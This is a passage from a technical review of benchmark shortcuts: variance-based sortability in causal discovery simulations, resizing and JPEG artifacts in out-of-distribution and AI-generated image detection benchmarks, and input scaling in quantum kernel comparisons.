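They checked this by simulating unstandardised data with increasingly unequal noise, and every squared-error method they tried got worse. But very unequal noise probably also lowers varsortability, since a cause with strong noise can have a higher variance than its effects. The test therefore does not fully separate the two explanations.

Ng and colleagues also show that GOLEM-NV fails on raw data with a varsortability of 0.97. Its graphs needed about 120 corrections, while a graph with no arrows would have needed 50. This is weak evidence against Reisach and colleagues, because they had predicted that GOLEM-NV would do badly on such data. GOLEM-NV did well on both raw and standardised data when it started from another algorithm's good solution. This result is more informative, as the search seems to fail by getting stuck in poor solutions near its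 starting point.

#### Changing the noise but keeping the variances

An experiment in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to separating the two causes. It uses hybrid systems in which each variable keeps its original variance but its noise has the variance it would have after standardisation. In the chain, X₄ keeps its variance of 4 while its noise variance falls from 1 to 0.25. X₃'s contribution to that variance must then rise from 3 to 3.75, which requires a weight of about 1.12 instead of 1.

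The hybrids had unequal noise but kept the variance order almost intact, with a varsortability of about 0.99. On 100-variable graphs, NOTEARS had a median F1 on the hybrids between its scores on ordinary and standardised data. This suggests that neither the loss of the variance order nor unequal noise fully explains why it does worse on standardised data.

| Data | Varsortability | Noise variances | NOTEARS F1 |
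|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | High | Equal | 0.96 |
| Hybrid | High | As after standardising | 0.72 |
| Standardised | 0.5 | As after standardising | 0.47 |

The last figure comes from a separate run, in which NOTEARS scored 0.94 on the raw data. At face value, unequal noise accounts for about half the drop and the missing variance order for the rest. This split is rough because the hybrids also change how closely the variables follow their causes. Noise makes up a quarter of X₄'s variance in both the original and the standardised data, but only a sixteenth in the hybrid. Ormaniec and colleagues tuned NOTEARS separately for each kind of data, including the cut-off below which it deletes weak arrows, so a cut-off suited only to raw data can't explain the difference.

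Lohse and Wahl (2024), in *Sortability of Time Series Data*, found further support for a role of variance. They grouped simulated time series by varsortability, and DYNOTEARS scored higher as varsortability rose. The improvement came from arrows within a time step, while accuracy on arrows from earlier steps stayed about the same. Where varsortability was low, DYNOTEARS did better when they standardised the data first, as we would expect if the raw variances were causing errors. If the simulated noises had equal variances, a common choice, the equal-noise explanation predicts that standardising would make DYNOTEARS do worse.

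The two explanations have much the same consequence for someone who wants to use NOTEARS on real data. Noise variances can be equal in only one set of units, up to a common factor, and converting one column from metres to centimetres makes them unequal. Unless there is reason to think the real data were recorded in those units, scores on raw simulations are weak evidence of how well the algorithm will do.

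### A pattern that survives standardisation

Standardising removes the differences in variance but leaves the correlations unchanged. In the chain, the noise always has variance 1 while the total variance grows, so noise makes up a smaller share of each successive variable's variance and the correlations between neighbours rise, from 0.71 to 0.82 to 0.87. Reisach and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that someone could use such a rise to guess which way a chain runs, even from standardised data.

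Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, turned this observation into a second measure. Ideally it would use the share of each variable's variance that its direct causes explain, but computing that share requires the true graph. They instead predict each variable from all the others and compute

R² = 1 − (variance of the prediction error) / (variance of the variable).

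The units cancel, so R² is invariant to rescaling. R²-sortability is defined like varsortability, with R² in place of the variance. The chain shows the difference between the two measures:

| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | Sortability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, raw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Variance, standardised | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| R², raw or standardised | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

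R² dips at X₄ because the last variable has no effect to help predict it. This dip matters less in longer chains. Reisach and colleagues prove that R² approaches 1 along a chain if the average logarithm of the weights' sizes is above zero and the noise variances are bounded. For sizes spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, the average logarithm is about 0.16, so the most common choice of weights meets the first condition. Far down such a chain, each variable is almost an exact copy of its cause once both are standardised.

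The matching baseline, R²-SortnRegress, sorts variables by R² and then proceeds like sortnregress. In 1,000 standardised simulations with 20 variables, Reisach and colleagues compared it with two established algorithms: PC, which tests whether variables are independent given others, and FGES, which searches for the best-fitting graph. On graphs where every edge was equally likely, the baseline beat PC and matched or exceeded FGES when R²-sortability was close to 1. On graphs where a few variables had many connections, it beat both except at the lowest values of R²-sortability. R²-sortability was often high even though the weights, between 0.5 and 1, were too small to satisfy the condition for chains.

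Standardising a benchmark can make sortnregress fail, but it removes only one of the two shortcuts. An algorithm trained on simulated data may learn to use the other, the correlation pattern, without anyone intending it. Ormaniec and colleagues tested AVICI, a neural network trained on standardised simulations. Like R²-SortnRegress, AVICI did better on such simulations than on data without that pattern, which suggests that it had learned to use it.

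### Standardising inside the simulation

Ormaniec and colleagues propose internally standardised models to produce data without the correlation pattern. The simulation standardises each variable before using it to generate its effects, so variance does not build up.

In the chain, X₂ = X₁ + noise has variance 2, and the simulation divides it by √2 before computing X₃. X₃ and X₄ therefore also have variance 2 before they are standardised. Every pair of neighbours has a correlation of 0.71. The R² values are 0.50, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.50, the same from either end of the chain, and R²-sortability is exactly 0.5.

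Ormaniec and colleagues prove that the causes in a linear model of this kind can never explain more than

1 − σ² / (m²w² + σ²)

of a variable's variance, where σ² is the noise variance, m the largest number of direct causes and w the largest weight. The relationships therefore don't become almost exact in large graphs, as they can in ordinary simulations. With one cause per variable and weights of up to 2, for example, the limit is 80% if σ² is 1.

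A second pair of theorems concerns what someone could infer from the data if they knew how the benchmark was made. Some graphs, such as X₁ → X₂ → X₃ and its reverse, are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same independences between variables. With linear models and Gaussian noise, you normally can't tell such graphs apart using data alone. Ormaniec and colleagues consider graphs that have no loops even when the arrows' directions are ignored. In ordinary simulations with equal noise and all weights above 1 in absolute value, someone who knows these settings can still direct nearly every undecided arrow after standardisation, because correlations rise along the arrows. With internal standardisation and Gaussian noise, knowing the weights' range does not help. This last result does not extend to all graphs, so some information about direction may remain in denser ones.

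The comparison of the three kinds of data used 100-variable graphs with weights between 0.5 and 2. The table gives median F1 scores after tuning each algorithm for each kind of data.

| Algorithm | Raw | Standardised afterwards | Internally standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOLEM-EV | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| NOTEARS | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| PC | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| GOLEM-NV | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

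GOLEM-EV drops from first place to last, and PC rises from third to first. Small differences in the table mean little. For example, PC does not depend on units, so its change from 0.62 to 0.57 is probably due to different random graphs.

All four algorithms do better on internally standardised data than on data standardised afterwards, perhaps because almost exact relationships in the latter make independence tests unreliable and leave the noise variances very unequal. NOTEARS scores 0.76 without any help from varsortability, so it finds some structure in other ways. The advantage of internal standardisation depends on the weights, however. With weights between 0.3 and 0.8, variance builds up much less, and NOTEARS scores 0.84 on internally standardised data and 0.83 on data standardised afterwards.

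### Sortability in real data

Whether a benchmark should contain these patterns depends on whether real data do. Few real datasets have a known causal graph, and the results on those few conflict. Lohse and Wahl measured both kinds of sortability on river flows, where water runs from one station to the next, and on the Causal Chamber, a set of physical devices built to test such algorithms. The values for the protein data are from Reisach and colleagues' 2023 paper, which reports a higher varsortability than the 0.57 reported in 2021.

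| Data | Varsortability | R²-sortability |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling proteins | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Danube | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Upper Colorado | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| Causal Chamber, 17 datasets | 0.78 to 1.00 | 0.01 to 0.46 |

In the Causal Chamber, variance mostly grows from cause to effect, as in the simulations, but along the Danube it falls almost everywhere. Lohse and Wahl suggest this is because the river widens downstream, which dampens the effect of extreme flows. They conclude that scale can carry causal information and that researchers should not dismiss it as arbitrary.

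That information is hard to use because the Danube and the Causal Chamber would require sorting in opposite directions. A researcher has to know beforehand which direction applies, and knowing that may already answer much of the causal question. On the Danube, even sorting in the right direction, by decreasing variance, gave an F1 of only 0.20, compared with 0.11 for a random order and 0.56 for PCMCI+, an algorithm based on independence tests.

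High R²-sortability did not make the protein data easy either. R²-SortnRegress's graphs needed 14.4 corrections on average, compared with 11.4 for PC and 17 for a graph with no arrows. Reisach and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report R²-sortability and include R²-SortnRegress as a baseline. They made the same recommendation for varsortability and sortnregress in 2021. Ferdous and Gani's toolkit now records varsortability for every dataset it generates and runs sortnregress and the random-order baseline by default.

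## Image detection benchmarks whose two classes were processed differently

A detection benchmark contains two classes of images, such as photographs and AI-generated pictures, and scores a system on how well it tells them apart. If the benchmark's builders resized or compressed the two classes differently, a system can score well by recognising the processing, much as sortnregress recovers a causal order from variances alone. The test images were usually processed in the same way as the training images, so relying on this difference does not lower the system's score.

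Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of photographs and generated images. A detector labels every image with traces of JPEG compression as real and every other image as generated. Its accuracy depends entirely on how someone saved the files:

| Photographs | Generated images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Lossless | 100% |
| JPEG | JPEG | 50% |
| Lossless | Lossless | 50% |
| Lossless | JPEG | 0% |

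### Unfamiliar images at 32 × 32 pixels

A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will give one of its ten labels even to a picture of something else. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging such pictures. Researchers often train a network on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs 32 pixels wide, and test whether a detection method can tell new CIFAR-10 images from those of another dataset.

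Images in both classes must have the same dimensions. In 2017 Liang and colleagues shrank pictures from LSUN, a collection of scenes, and TinyImageNet, a collection of objects, to 32 × 32 pixels and released them as two test sets, which became standard. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) found that faulty resizing had left visible noise in both sets.

To show how much this noise gives away, they built a detector that needs no neural network. It first computes an image's total variation,

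TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

where the sum covers all pairs of neighbouring pixels. The smoothness score is then the distance from the training images' average:

s(x) = |TV(x) − average TV of the training images|.

Aliasing raises the total variation because it leaves sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels. In the striped row used earlier to explain aliasing, neighbours differ by 1 without a filter and by 1/9 with one, so the unfiltered row has 81 times the total variation.

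Tack and colleagues also made corrected sets of 10,000 images each with a standard resizing function from PyTorch's image library. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a random foreign image gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. The table compares the smoothness score with four neural methods, all trained on CIFAR-10 without labels.

| Method | LSUN, faulty | LSUN, corrected | ImageNet, faulty | ImageNet, corrected |
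|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score | 95.7 | 44.1 | 90.5 | 52.8 |
| Rot | 89.2 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 |
| GOAD | 89.3 | 78.8 | 91.8 | 83.3 |
| Rot+Trans | 92.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 | 86.7 |
| CSI | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |

On the faulty LSUN set, the smoothness score beats three of the four neural methods. On the corrected sets, it is no better than guessing. The neural methods score 4 to 12 points lower there, so the fault had inflated their scores, but their ranking stays the same.

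The corrected sets also contain different pictures, which Tack and colleagues drew from LSUN's training images and a 30-class subset of ImageNet, so part of the drop could come from the content. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (Anirudh and Thiagarajan, 2022) avoided this problem by shrinking the same 10,000 LSUN images in four ways. The figures below are the percentages of LSUN images that each method wrongly accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, so lower is better.

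| Method | Nearest pixel | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 41.5 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 45.3 |
| Energy | 28.6 | 34.5 | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| Gram matrices | 1.8 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 46.3 |
| AMP | 7.1 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

Every method does better on the nearest-pixel images, which are unfiltered and which Anirudh and Thiagarajan consider the most similar to the standard LSUN set. The resizing function does change the ranking here. The Gram matrix method, which looks for unusual correlations between a network's internal features, falls from first place to third or last. AMP is Anirudh and Thiagarajan's own method, but the Gram matrix method's drop doesn't depend on how well AMP does.

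#### A detector that ignores the arrangement of pixels

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, had already tried an even cruder baseline. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussian distributions to the individual pixel values of CIFAR-10, separately for each colour channel, and flagged images whose values were unlikely under it. This model knows nothing about which pixels are neighbours. Its average precision was 99.77% on resized LSUN and 99.03% on resized TinyImageNet. (Average precision is the share of flagged images that are truly foreign, averaged over the possible thresholds with more weight on those that find many additional foreign images.)

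The mixture also reached 96.84% on a version of TinyImageNet made by cropping a small window from each picture instead of shrinking it, so faulty resizing alone doesn't explain these scores. The baseline shows that the benchmark requires little understanding of the images, while the interpolation test is better evidence about resizing.

Ahmed and Courville also point out that TinyImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are CIFAR-10 categories. A method therefore loses points for recognising a TinyImageNet dog as a familiar animal, but not for reacting to resizing noise.

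They recommend holding out one category of a dataset, training on the others and testing whether the method detects images from the held-out category. All the images then come from the same collection and are prepared the same way. On CIFAR-10, the pixel mixture's average precision fell to 11.17%, about what random guessing would give when one image in ten belongs to the held-out category.

### JPEG photographs and lossless fakes

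Detectors of AI-generated images are especially vulnerable to differences in how the two classes were processed. An object classifier can still recognise a cow after mild compression, but a generated image may look exactly like a photograph, so the detector has to rely on faint traces in the pixels. Resizing and compression create and alter such traces.

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) compared six collections used to train and test detectors of generated images. In all six, the generated images were lossless PNG files, while most or all of the photographs had been compressed as JPEGs. GenImage, one of the largest, combines ImageNet's photographs with a similar number of images from eight generators. Most of its photographs have a JPEG quality of 96.

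The usual test on GenImage is to train a detector on one generator's images and score it on the others'. Grommelt and colleagues did this with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and then compressed the test images. At quality 95, where the compression is hardly visible, average accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. At quality 80 it was 50.6%. The detectors classified compressed fakes as real but rarely classified photographs as fake.

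#### Two explanations for the drop

The detectors may have learned to treat JPEG traces as a sign that an image is real, or they may have learned actual traces of generation, which compression then erased. *FAIR* (2026), which also tests detectors on compressed GenImage images, gives the second kind of explanation, describing JPEG as a filter that destroys fine texture. Both explanations predict that detectors will classify compressed fakes as real, so testing on compressed fakes cannot show which explanation is right.

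Compressing photographs can test the first explanation, because a photograph has no traces of generation to lose. Grommelt and colleagues gave lossless face photographs from FFHQ to the detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney, and it classified 80.45% of them as real. As the first explanation predicts, that share rose with compression, to 94.84% at quality 95, 98.93% at quality 90 and 100% at quality 60.

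One gap remains. The fifth of the photographs that the detector first got wrong might have contained fine textures that happened to resemble traces of generation, and compression would have erased those too. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, closed this gap with an experiment in which they controlled the training data. They trained three detectors on 800 photographs and 800 matching images from the generator FLUX, changing only which class they compressed. They then compressed test images at a range of qualities and measured the score shift,

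Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x),

where T is the compression and C(x) is the detector's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that image x is generated. A negative shift means that compression makes an image look more real.

| Training data | Average shift, photographs | Average shift, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Random compression of both classes | 0.077 | −0.030 |
| Only photographs compressed | −0.489 | −0.571 |
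| Only generated images compressed | 0.624 | 0.252 |

The effect reverses when only the generated training images are JPEGs, and compressing a real photograph then makes the detector classify it as fake. The loss of generation traces during compression cannot explain this.

Ricker and colleagues propose measuring bias by adding the average score shifts of the two classes. They argue that if compression merely erased the evidence, both classes should move towards 0.5 and the shifts should cancel. For example, photographs might go from 0.1 to 0.5 and generated images from 0.9 to 0.5. But this assumes that a detector outputs 0.5 when it has no evidence. If a detector instead scores every image 0, meaning real, unless it finds a trace of generation, erasing the traces would lower the scores of generated images and leave those of photographs unchanged. The sum would then suggest a bias even if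 the training data were perfectly matched. The shift on photographs alone is safer evidence of bias.

Ordinary robustness tests compress both classes equally and report accuracy. In Ricker and colleagues' experiment, such a test gives very similar results for the second and third detectors, even though they make opposite mistakes.

#### Size as a clue

Each generator in GenImage produces images of a fixed size, while the photographs vary in size and are mostly around 450 pixels on each side. Resizing images to the 224 × 224 pixels used by the ResNet-50 detector shrinks a typical photograph by about half, but shrinks a 256-pixel image from the generator GLIDE only slightly. The detector can learn to recognise this difference in shrinkage.

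Grommelt and colleagues tested this by sorting photographs by size. They used detectors trained on data with matched compression, because the original ones classified nearly every JPEG photograph as real. The detector for BigGAN, whose images are 128 pixels wide, was accurate on most photographs but did badly on very small ones. The Midjourney detector, trained on 1,024-pixel images, did worse on large photographs. Detectors for generators with 512-pixel images showed no clear trend, as we would expect when many photographs are about that size. Some size ranges contained few photographs, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single value.

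### Retraining on matched data

Grommelt and colleagues then retrained the detectors in two steps. They first kept only photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and compressed the generated images to the same quality. This raised average accuracy on compressed test images:

| Compression of the test images | Original training data | Matched compression |
|---|---|---|
| Quality 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| Quality 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
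| Quality 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

Even the retrained detectors do worse as compression increases, so the two explanations can both be true. The mismatched training data caused much of the original detectors' drop in performance at high quality, but heavier compression probably also removes or obscures real traces of generation.

In the second step, Grommelt and colleagues also matched image size. For the three generators that produce 512-pixel images, they kept only photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side and balanced the subjects. Although this cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, average accuracy across all generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50, and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a newer type of network.

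The improvement is surprising because the format difference exists for every generator in GenImage and should have helped the original detectors on all of them. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that without this shortcut, a detector has to learn traces of generation that carry over better to other generators. They also note that generators trained on JPEG photographs imitate compression traces. The original detectors may have learned to tell real JPEG traces from one generator's imitations, which would not transfer well to another generator.

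Some of the gain may come from changes other than matching. The retrained detectors also received images cropped to 450 pixels before the final resizing, and Grommelt and colleagues compressed the lossless test images to quality 96. Removing the clues lowered some scores, though. For detectors trained on Stable Diffusion, accuracy on Wukong images fell by about 7 points. Both generators produce 512-pixel images, so their shared size had probably raised the original score.

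#### The same generators against different photographs

A detector's score can also depend on which real photographs the benchmark uses. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues, 2024) tested existing detectors with six sources of photographs. DIRE, which measures how accurately a generator can reconstruct an image, had an average AUROC of 99.7% with JPEG photographs from COCO and 45.5% with uncompressed ones from RAISE. For images from DALL·E 2 alone, the figures were 99.9% and 44.7%.

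Compression is a likely cause but does not explain everything, since DIRE scored only 53.4% with photographs from LSUN, which are also JPEGs. Cozzolino and colleagues' own detector learns only from photographs, by modelling how predictable their pixels are. The version with the best overall average scored between 85.9% and 92.2% with each of the six sources.

### Does compression help detection?

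A detector that isn't trained on real and fake images cannot learn a difference in file format between them, but such a difference can still affect its test scores. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) examined such detectors on 800 photographs and 700 generated images from GenImage. One method passes each image through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, which compresses the image into a short code and rebuilds it. Generated images should be rebuilt with less error than photographs. A second neural network measures the error, and Zhou and Wang tried both AlexNet and VGG-16 for this step.

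With AlexNet, stronger compression seemed to make detection easier. Zhou and Wang attribute this to the file formats, because the photographs had already been JPEG-compressed and another round initially harmed them less than it harmed the lossless fakes. Zhou and Wang then repeated the test with every image first saved as a quality-95 JPEG. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

| Network and starting files | Before further compression | Quality 70 | Quality 50 |
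|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, original files | 74.0 | 75.7 | 76.2 |
| AlexNet, all saved at quality 95 | 74.9 | 75.3 | 76.0 |
| VGG-16, original files | 82.5 | 79.4 | 77.6 |
| VGG-16, all saved at quality 95 | 83.5 | 79.0 | 77.5 |

Matching the formats halves the rise for AlexNet, from 2.2 points to 1.1. Almost all of the remaining rise comes from BigGAN images, on which AUROC increases from 87.9% to 97.9%. With only 100 images per generator, an overall rise of about a point means little, but a ten-point rise for one generator needs an explanation. Zhou and Wang suspect that enlarged low-resolution images react unusually to compression.

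Saving every image as a JPEG at quality 95 also matches only the last processing step. The photographs have been compressed at least twice and the fakes once, so some of the remaining effect could come from that difference.

Matching the formats changed the scores before further compression by no more than 1 point, so for these methods the mismatch mainly distorted conclusions about robustness. Resizing changed the scores much more. With VGG-16, the AUROC for BigGAN was 91.1% when Zhou and Wang resized each image's shorter side to 512 pixels, and 52.8% when they cropped at the original resolution. For Midjourney, it was 83.4% with resizing and 98.9% with cropping. BigGAN's images are small, and enlarging them makes them smooth and presumably easy to rebuild, so the high score may reflect their size more than how BigGAN makes images.

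### Two classes that differ in their file headers

Two classes saved as JPEGs have still been processed differently if their JPEG settings differ. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a combination of detectors on 2,000 face images, half FFHQ photographs and half StyleGAN images, all 1,024-pixel JPEGs. The best single detector had an AUROC of 99.6%.

Singh and colleagues checked the quantisation tables of 250 images from each class. A quantisation table is stored in the file's header and lists how coarsely the JPEG software rounded each wave pattern. All the photographs they checked shared one table, and all the generated images shared another. The entries typically added up to 1,483 for the photographs and 375 for the generated images, so the photographs were more heavily compressed. A short program could separate the two groups using only the file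 headers.

The detectors may have used this difference, but its presence doesn't prove that they did. They work on the decoded pixels, where coarse rounding leaves traces, and a detector that had learned to associate compression with real photographs would have an advantage here. Nobody had trained the best detector on these faces, so it would have had to learn that association from other images.

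The same detector scored 45.6% on a second collection of 80 screenshots, with a 95% interval from 33% to 59%. These images show different subjects, and the screenshot process rescaled and recompressed both classes in the same way. The detector may have failed because the images were of a new kind, or because the classes no longer differed in compression. Singh and colleagues say that saving both classes of faces identically and rescoring them would distinguish these explanations, but they have not done so.

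### Making the two classes match

Some recent benchmarks use the same final settings for every image. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) saves all its images with the same software and quantisation tables, which rules out the difference that Singh and colleagues found. A shared final step cannot undo earlier compression, though, and it sometimes creates a new clue to an image's class.

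*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) used photographs stored as WebP, another compressed format, and generated images stored as JPEGs. Saving both as JPEGs would have compressed the generated images twice on the same grid of 8 × 8 blocks. The photographs had lost their original grid in the conversion to WebP, so a detector could have learned that two aligned rounds of JPEG compression mean "fake". The study instead converted the generated images to WebP and left the photographs alone. According to the paper, this weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it.

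Randomly compressing the training images is a common way to make detectors more robust, but it also leaves differences between the two classes. Grommelt and colleagues note that their ranges of JPEG quality overlap more but still aren't equal, and that photographs that were already JPEGs are still compressed one more time than the fakes.

Matching image sizes can also introduce a difference between the classes, because it usually means altering only one of them. *AIGI-26* (2026) crops and resizes photographs to the same eight formats as its generated images, strips the metadata and saves everything at JPEG quality 100. For the widest format, it extends the sides of the photographs with mirrored, blurred strips. The generated images don't need this, so a detector trained on the dataset could learn to classify images with mirrored edges as real.

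A more thorough approach is to make each fake from a photograph, for example by passing it through a generator's autoencoder. Ricker and colleagues explain that the fake then keeps the photograph's subject and much of its processing history, and that detectors trained on such pairs do better on unfamiliar datasets. According to *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025), the two images in a pair can differ in how much fine detail they contain even when their pixels match closely, so one method also aligns their frequencies. Detectors may still use other differences that these methods leave unmatched.

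## How rescaling the data decides tests of quantum kernels

A detection benchmark misleads when its builders prepare the two classes of images differently. A comparison of two methods can mislead in a similar way if the researcher tunes the input scale for one and leaves it fixed for the other. This has happened in tests of quantum kernels, a proposed way of using quantum computers for classification.

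A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that gives two items a similarity score. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, uses these scores to add up weighted votes from the training items:

score(x) = b + Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x),

where yᵢ is the label of training item i (+1 or −1), αᵢ is a weight that the SVM learns, and b is a constant. The sign of the score gives the predicted class. The most common kernel is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

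k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²),

which equals 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The setting γ controls how fast it falls.

### Similarity as the overlap of two quantum states

A quantum kernel also gives two items a similarity score, but a quantum computer calculates it. In the simplest version, each feature gets its own qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer. For this purpose, we can picture a qubit's state as an arrow of length 1. The computer multiplies the feature by a scaling factor c and uses the result as a rotation angle, which by convention turns the arrow by half that angle. If two items differ by δ on a feature, their arrows end up cδ/2 apart. The overlap of the two states is the squared cosine of this angle, and the overlaps for separate features multiply:

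k(x, x′) = ∏ cos²(c(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)/2).

To estimate k, the computer applies the rotations for one item, undoes those for the other, and checks whether every qubit has returned to its starting state. The estimate is the share of runs in which they all have.

An ordinary computer can easily calculate this product. More complex designs entangle the qubits, so their joint state can't be described one qubit at a time. Simulating these designs on an ordinary computer can become infeasible as the number of qubits grows, so some researchers hope quantum kernels will achieve something classical ones cannot. Most of the experiments described here simulated small quantum computers on ordinary ones.

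Suppose two items have eight features and differ by 1 on each. Their similarity depends heavily on c:

| Scaling factor c | Quantum kernel | RBF kernel with γ = c²/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2π | 1 | 5 × 10⁻³⁵ |

If c is so large that all similarities between different items are near 0, the training items have almost no influence on a new item. Each training item still has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the SVM can memorise the training labels without learning anything about other items. If c is so small that all similarities are near 1, each training item's contribution is nearly the same for every new item. In the last row, where c = 2π, the two different items produce identical states because rotations repeat. The RBF kernel doesn't have this problem.

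Adding features makes the problem worse. At c = 1, each further feature that differs by 1 multiplies the similarity by 0.77, so 20 such features leave a similarity of only 0.005. To keep similarities in a useful range, c must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

A kernel's bandwidth is the width of the region around an item in which other items count as similar. Many papers call c the bandwidth because it determines this width, even though a larger c makes the region narrower.

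### A negative result that depended on the scale

Shaydulin and Wild (2022) introduced the idea of tuning a quantum kernel's bandwidth in *Importance of Kernel Bandwidth in Quantum Machine Learning*. The review *Non-variational supervised quantum kernel methods* (2026) credits Schuld and colleagues with the earlier, more general idea of rescaling data to control how complicated a function a quantum model can express.

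For their main example, Shaydulin and Wild reworked a 2021 experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which a quantum kernel had to distinguish two kinds of clothing in small images. Huang and colleagues compressed each image to d features and multiplied them by d/3. Accuracy fell as they added qubits and was close to guessing at about 20. Shaydulin and Wild reproduced this decline, then changed only the factor, to 0.05. Accuracy then rose as qubits were added, up to about 14, and came close to that of the best classical methods.

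With 19 features, the original rule of d/3 gives a scale of about 6.3, more than 120 times the better value. The rule also increases the scale as features are added, whereas the worked example suggests reducing it. Huang and colleagues had tuned the SVM and the classical competitors extensively but reported no tuning of the quantum encoding.

Shaydulin and Wild found the same sensitivity with two quantum kernels on three datasets (the clothing, handwritten Japanese characters and supernovae). Using the standardised data without further rescaling (c = 1) worked badly every time. They seem to have picked the best c by its accuracy on the test data, which inflates the tuned results somewhat. But a wide range of values worked well, so this is unlikely to explain an improvement from near guessing to near the best classical score.

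### Tuning both sides

*Empirical Evaluation of Quantum Kernel Methods for Classification* (Bhalgami, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of the effect. The quantum kernels were tuned over 13 values of c and the RBF kernel over 11 values of γ, each combined with seven values of C, the SVM's penalty for errors on the training data. This gave the quantum kernels a slight advantage, with 91 settings to the RBF kernel's 77.

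Bhalgami used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other four. Bhalgami chose c, γ and C using a further split within the training data, so the test items did not affect the choice. To prevent leakage, the software also refitted the preprocessing in each fold and recomputed the quantum kernel from the preprocessed data. The last preprocessing step was min–max scaling to the range from 0 to π.

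The 324 synthetic datasets covered every combination of four feature counts (2 to 8), three training sizes (50 to 200), three levels of label noise and three kinds of structure, with three random draws of each. In the "linear" structure, a flat boundary separates the classes. In "xor", the class depends on whether two features have the same sign. In the third, a positive control, a quantum encoding generated the labels, so a correctly programmed quantum kernel should do well.

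Bhalgami also used four real datasets, on irises, wines, breast tumours and radar signals. The table shows average accuracy with and without tuning c.

| | Synthetic data | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum kernels, c fixed at 1 | 0.606 | 0.617 |
| Quantum kernels, c tuned | 0.726 | 0.956 |

Both rows used the same circuits and data. An accuracy of 0.617 is very poor for these real datasets. In the breast tumour data, for example, about 63% of cases are benign, so a classifier that always predicts "benign" scores about 0.63.

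After tuning, the quantum kernels tied with the tuned classical ones on the real data. The differences ranged from −0.012 to +0.003, and none was statistically significant. On the synthetic data, the result depended on the structure:

| Structure | Average accuracy, quantum minus best classical | Datasets on which quantum won |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.002 | 3.7% |
| Xor | −0.026 | 21.3% |
| Positive control | +0.058 | 65.7% |

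The quantum kernels therefore did better on average only on data that a quantum encoding had labelled. The effect of tuning c was 0.120 on synthetic data and 0.339 on real data, larger than any of these average differences between quantum and classical methods. Bhalgami concludes that unequal tuning is enough to explain why published comparisons contradict each other, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove any particular result wrong.

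The direction of the result is more certain than the figure of 0.339, partly because the size of the effect depends on the default input range. A fixed c of 1 did badly with inputs between 0 and π, but a researcher who chose a smaller default range might have lost much less. The real datasets are also small and fairly easy, and no experiment used more than 300 items or eight qubits.

#### The spacing and limits of the search

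Giving both methods a similar number of settings does not guarantee a fair search. Bhalgami first tried eight values of c, none close enough to the best one, and the quantum kernel scored only 0.742 on the positive control. Cross-validated accuracy on that control was 0.767 at c = 0.81, 1.000 at c = 1 and 0.567 at c = 1.52. Without the control, Bhalgami would have reported that the quantum kernel was weak.

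Shaydulin and Wild, by contrast, found that a scaling factor of the right order of magnitude was often enough. One reason for the difference is that the entangling operations in Bhalgami's circuit depend on (π − cxᵢ)(π − cxⱼ), so changing c alters the kernel's shape as well as its width. The control may also exaggerate how sharply the results depend on c, because an encoding at the original scale presumably generated its labels, which would make c = 1 correct by construction.

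The search range matters too. On the synthetic data, tuning chose c = 0.01 in 1,900 folds, more often than any other value. This was the smallest value in that range, so a smaller one might have done better.

Such small values work in simulation because the computer calculates similarities exactly, and the SVM can use large weights to amplify tiny differences. In the worked example, c = 0.01 gives a similarity of 0.9998. A real quantum computer that estimated this similarity from 1,024 runs would get exactly 1 about four times in five. The scale that does best in simulation may therefore be unusable on a real device.

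### Preprocessing or part of the model?

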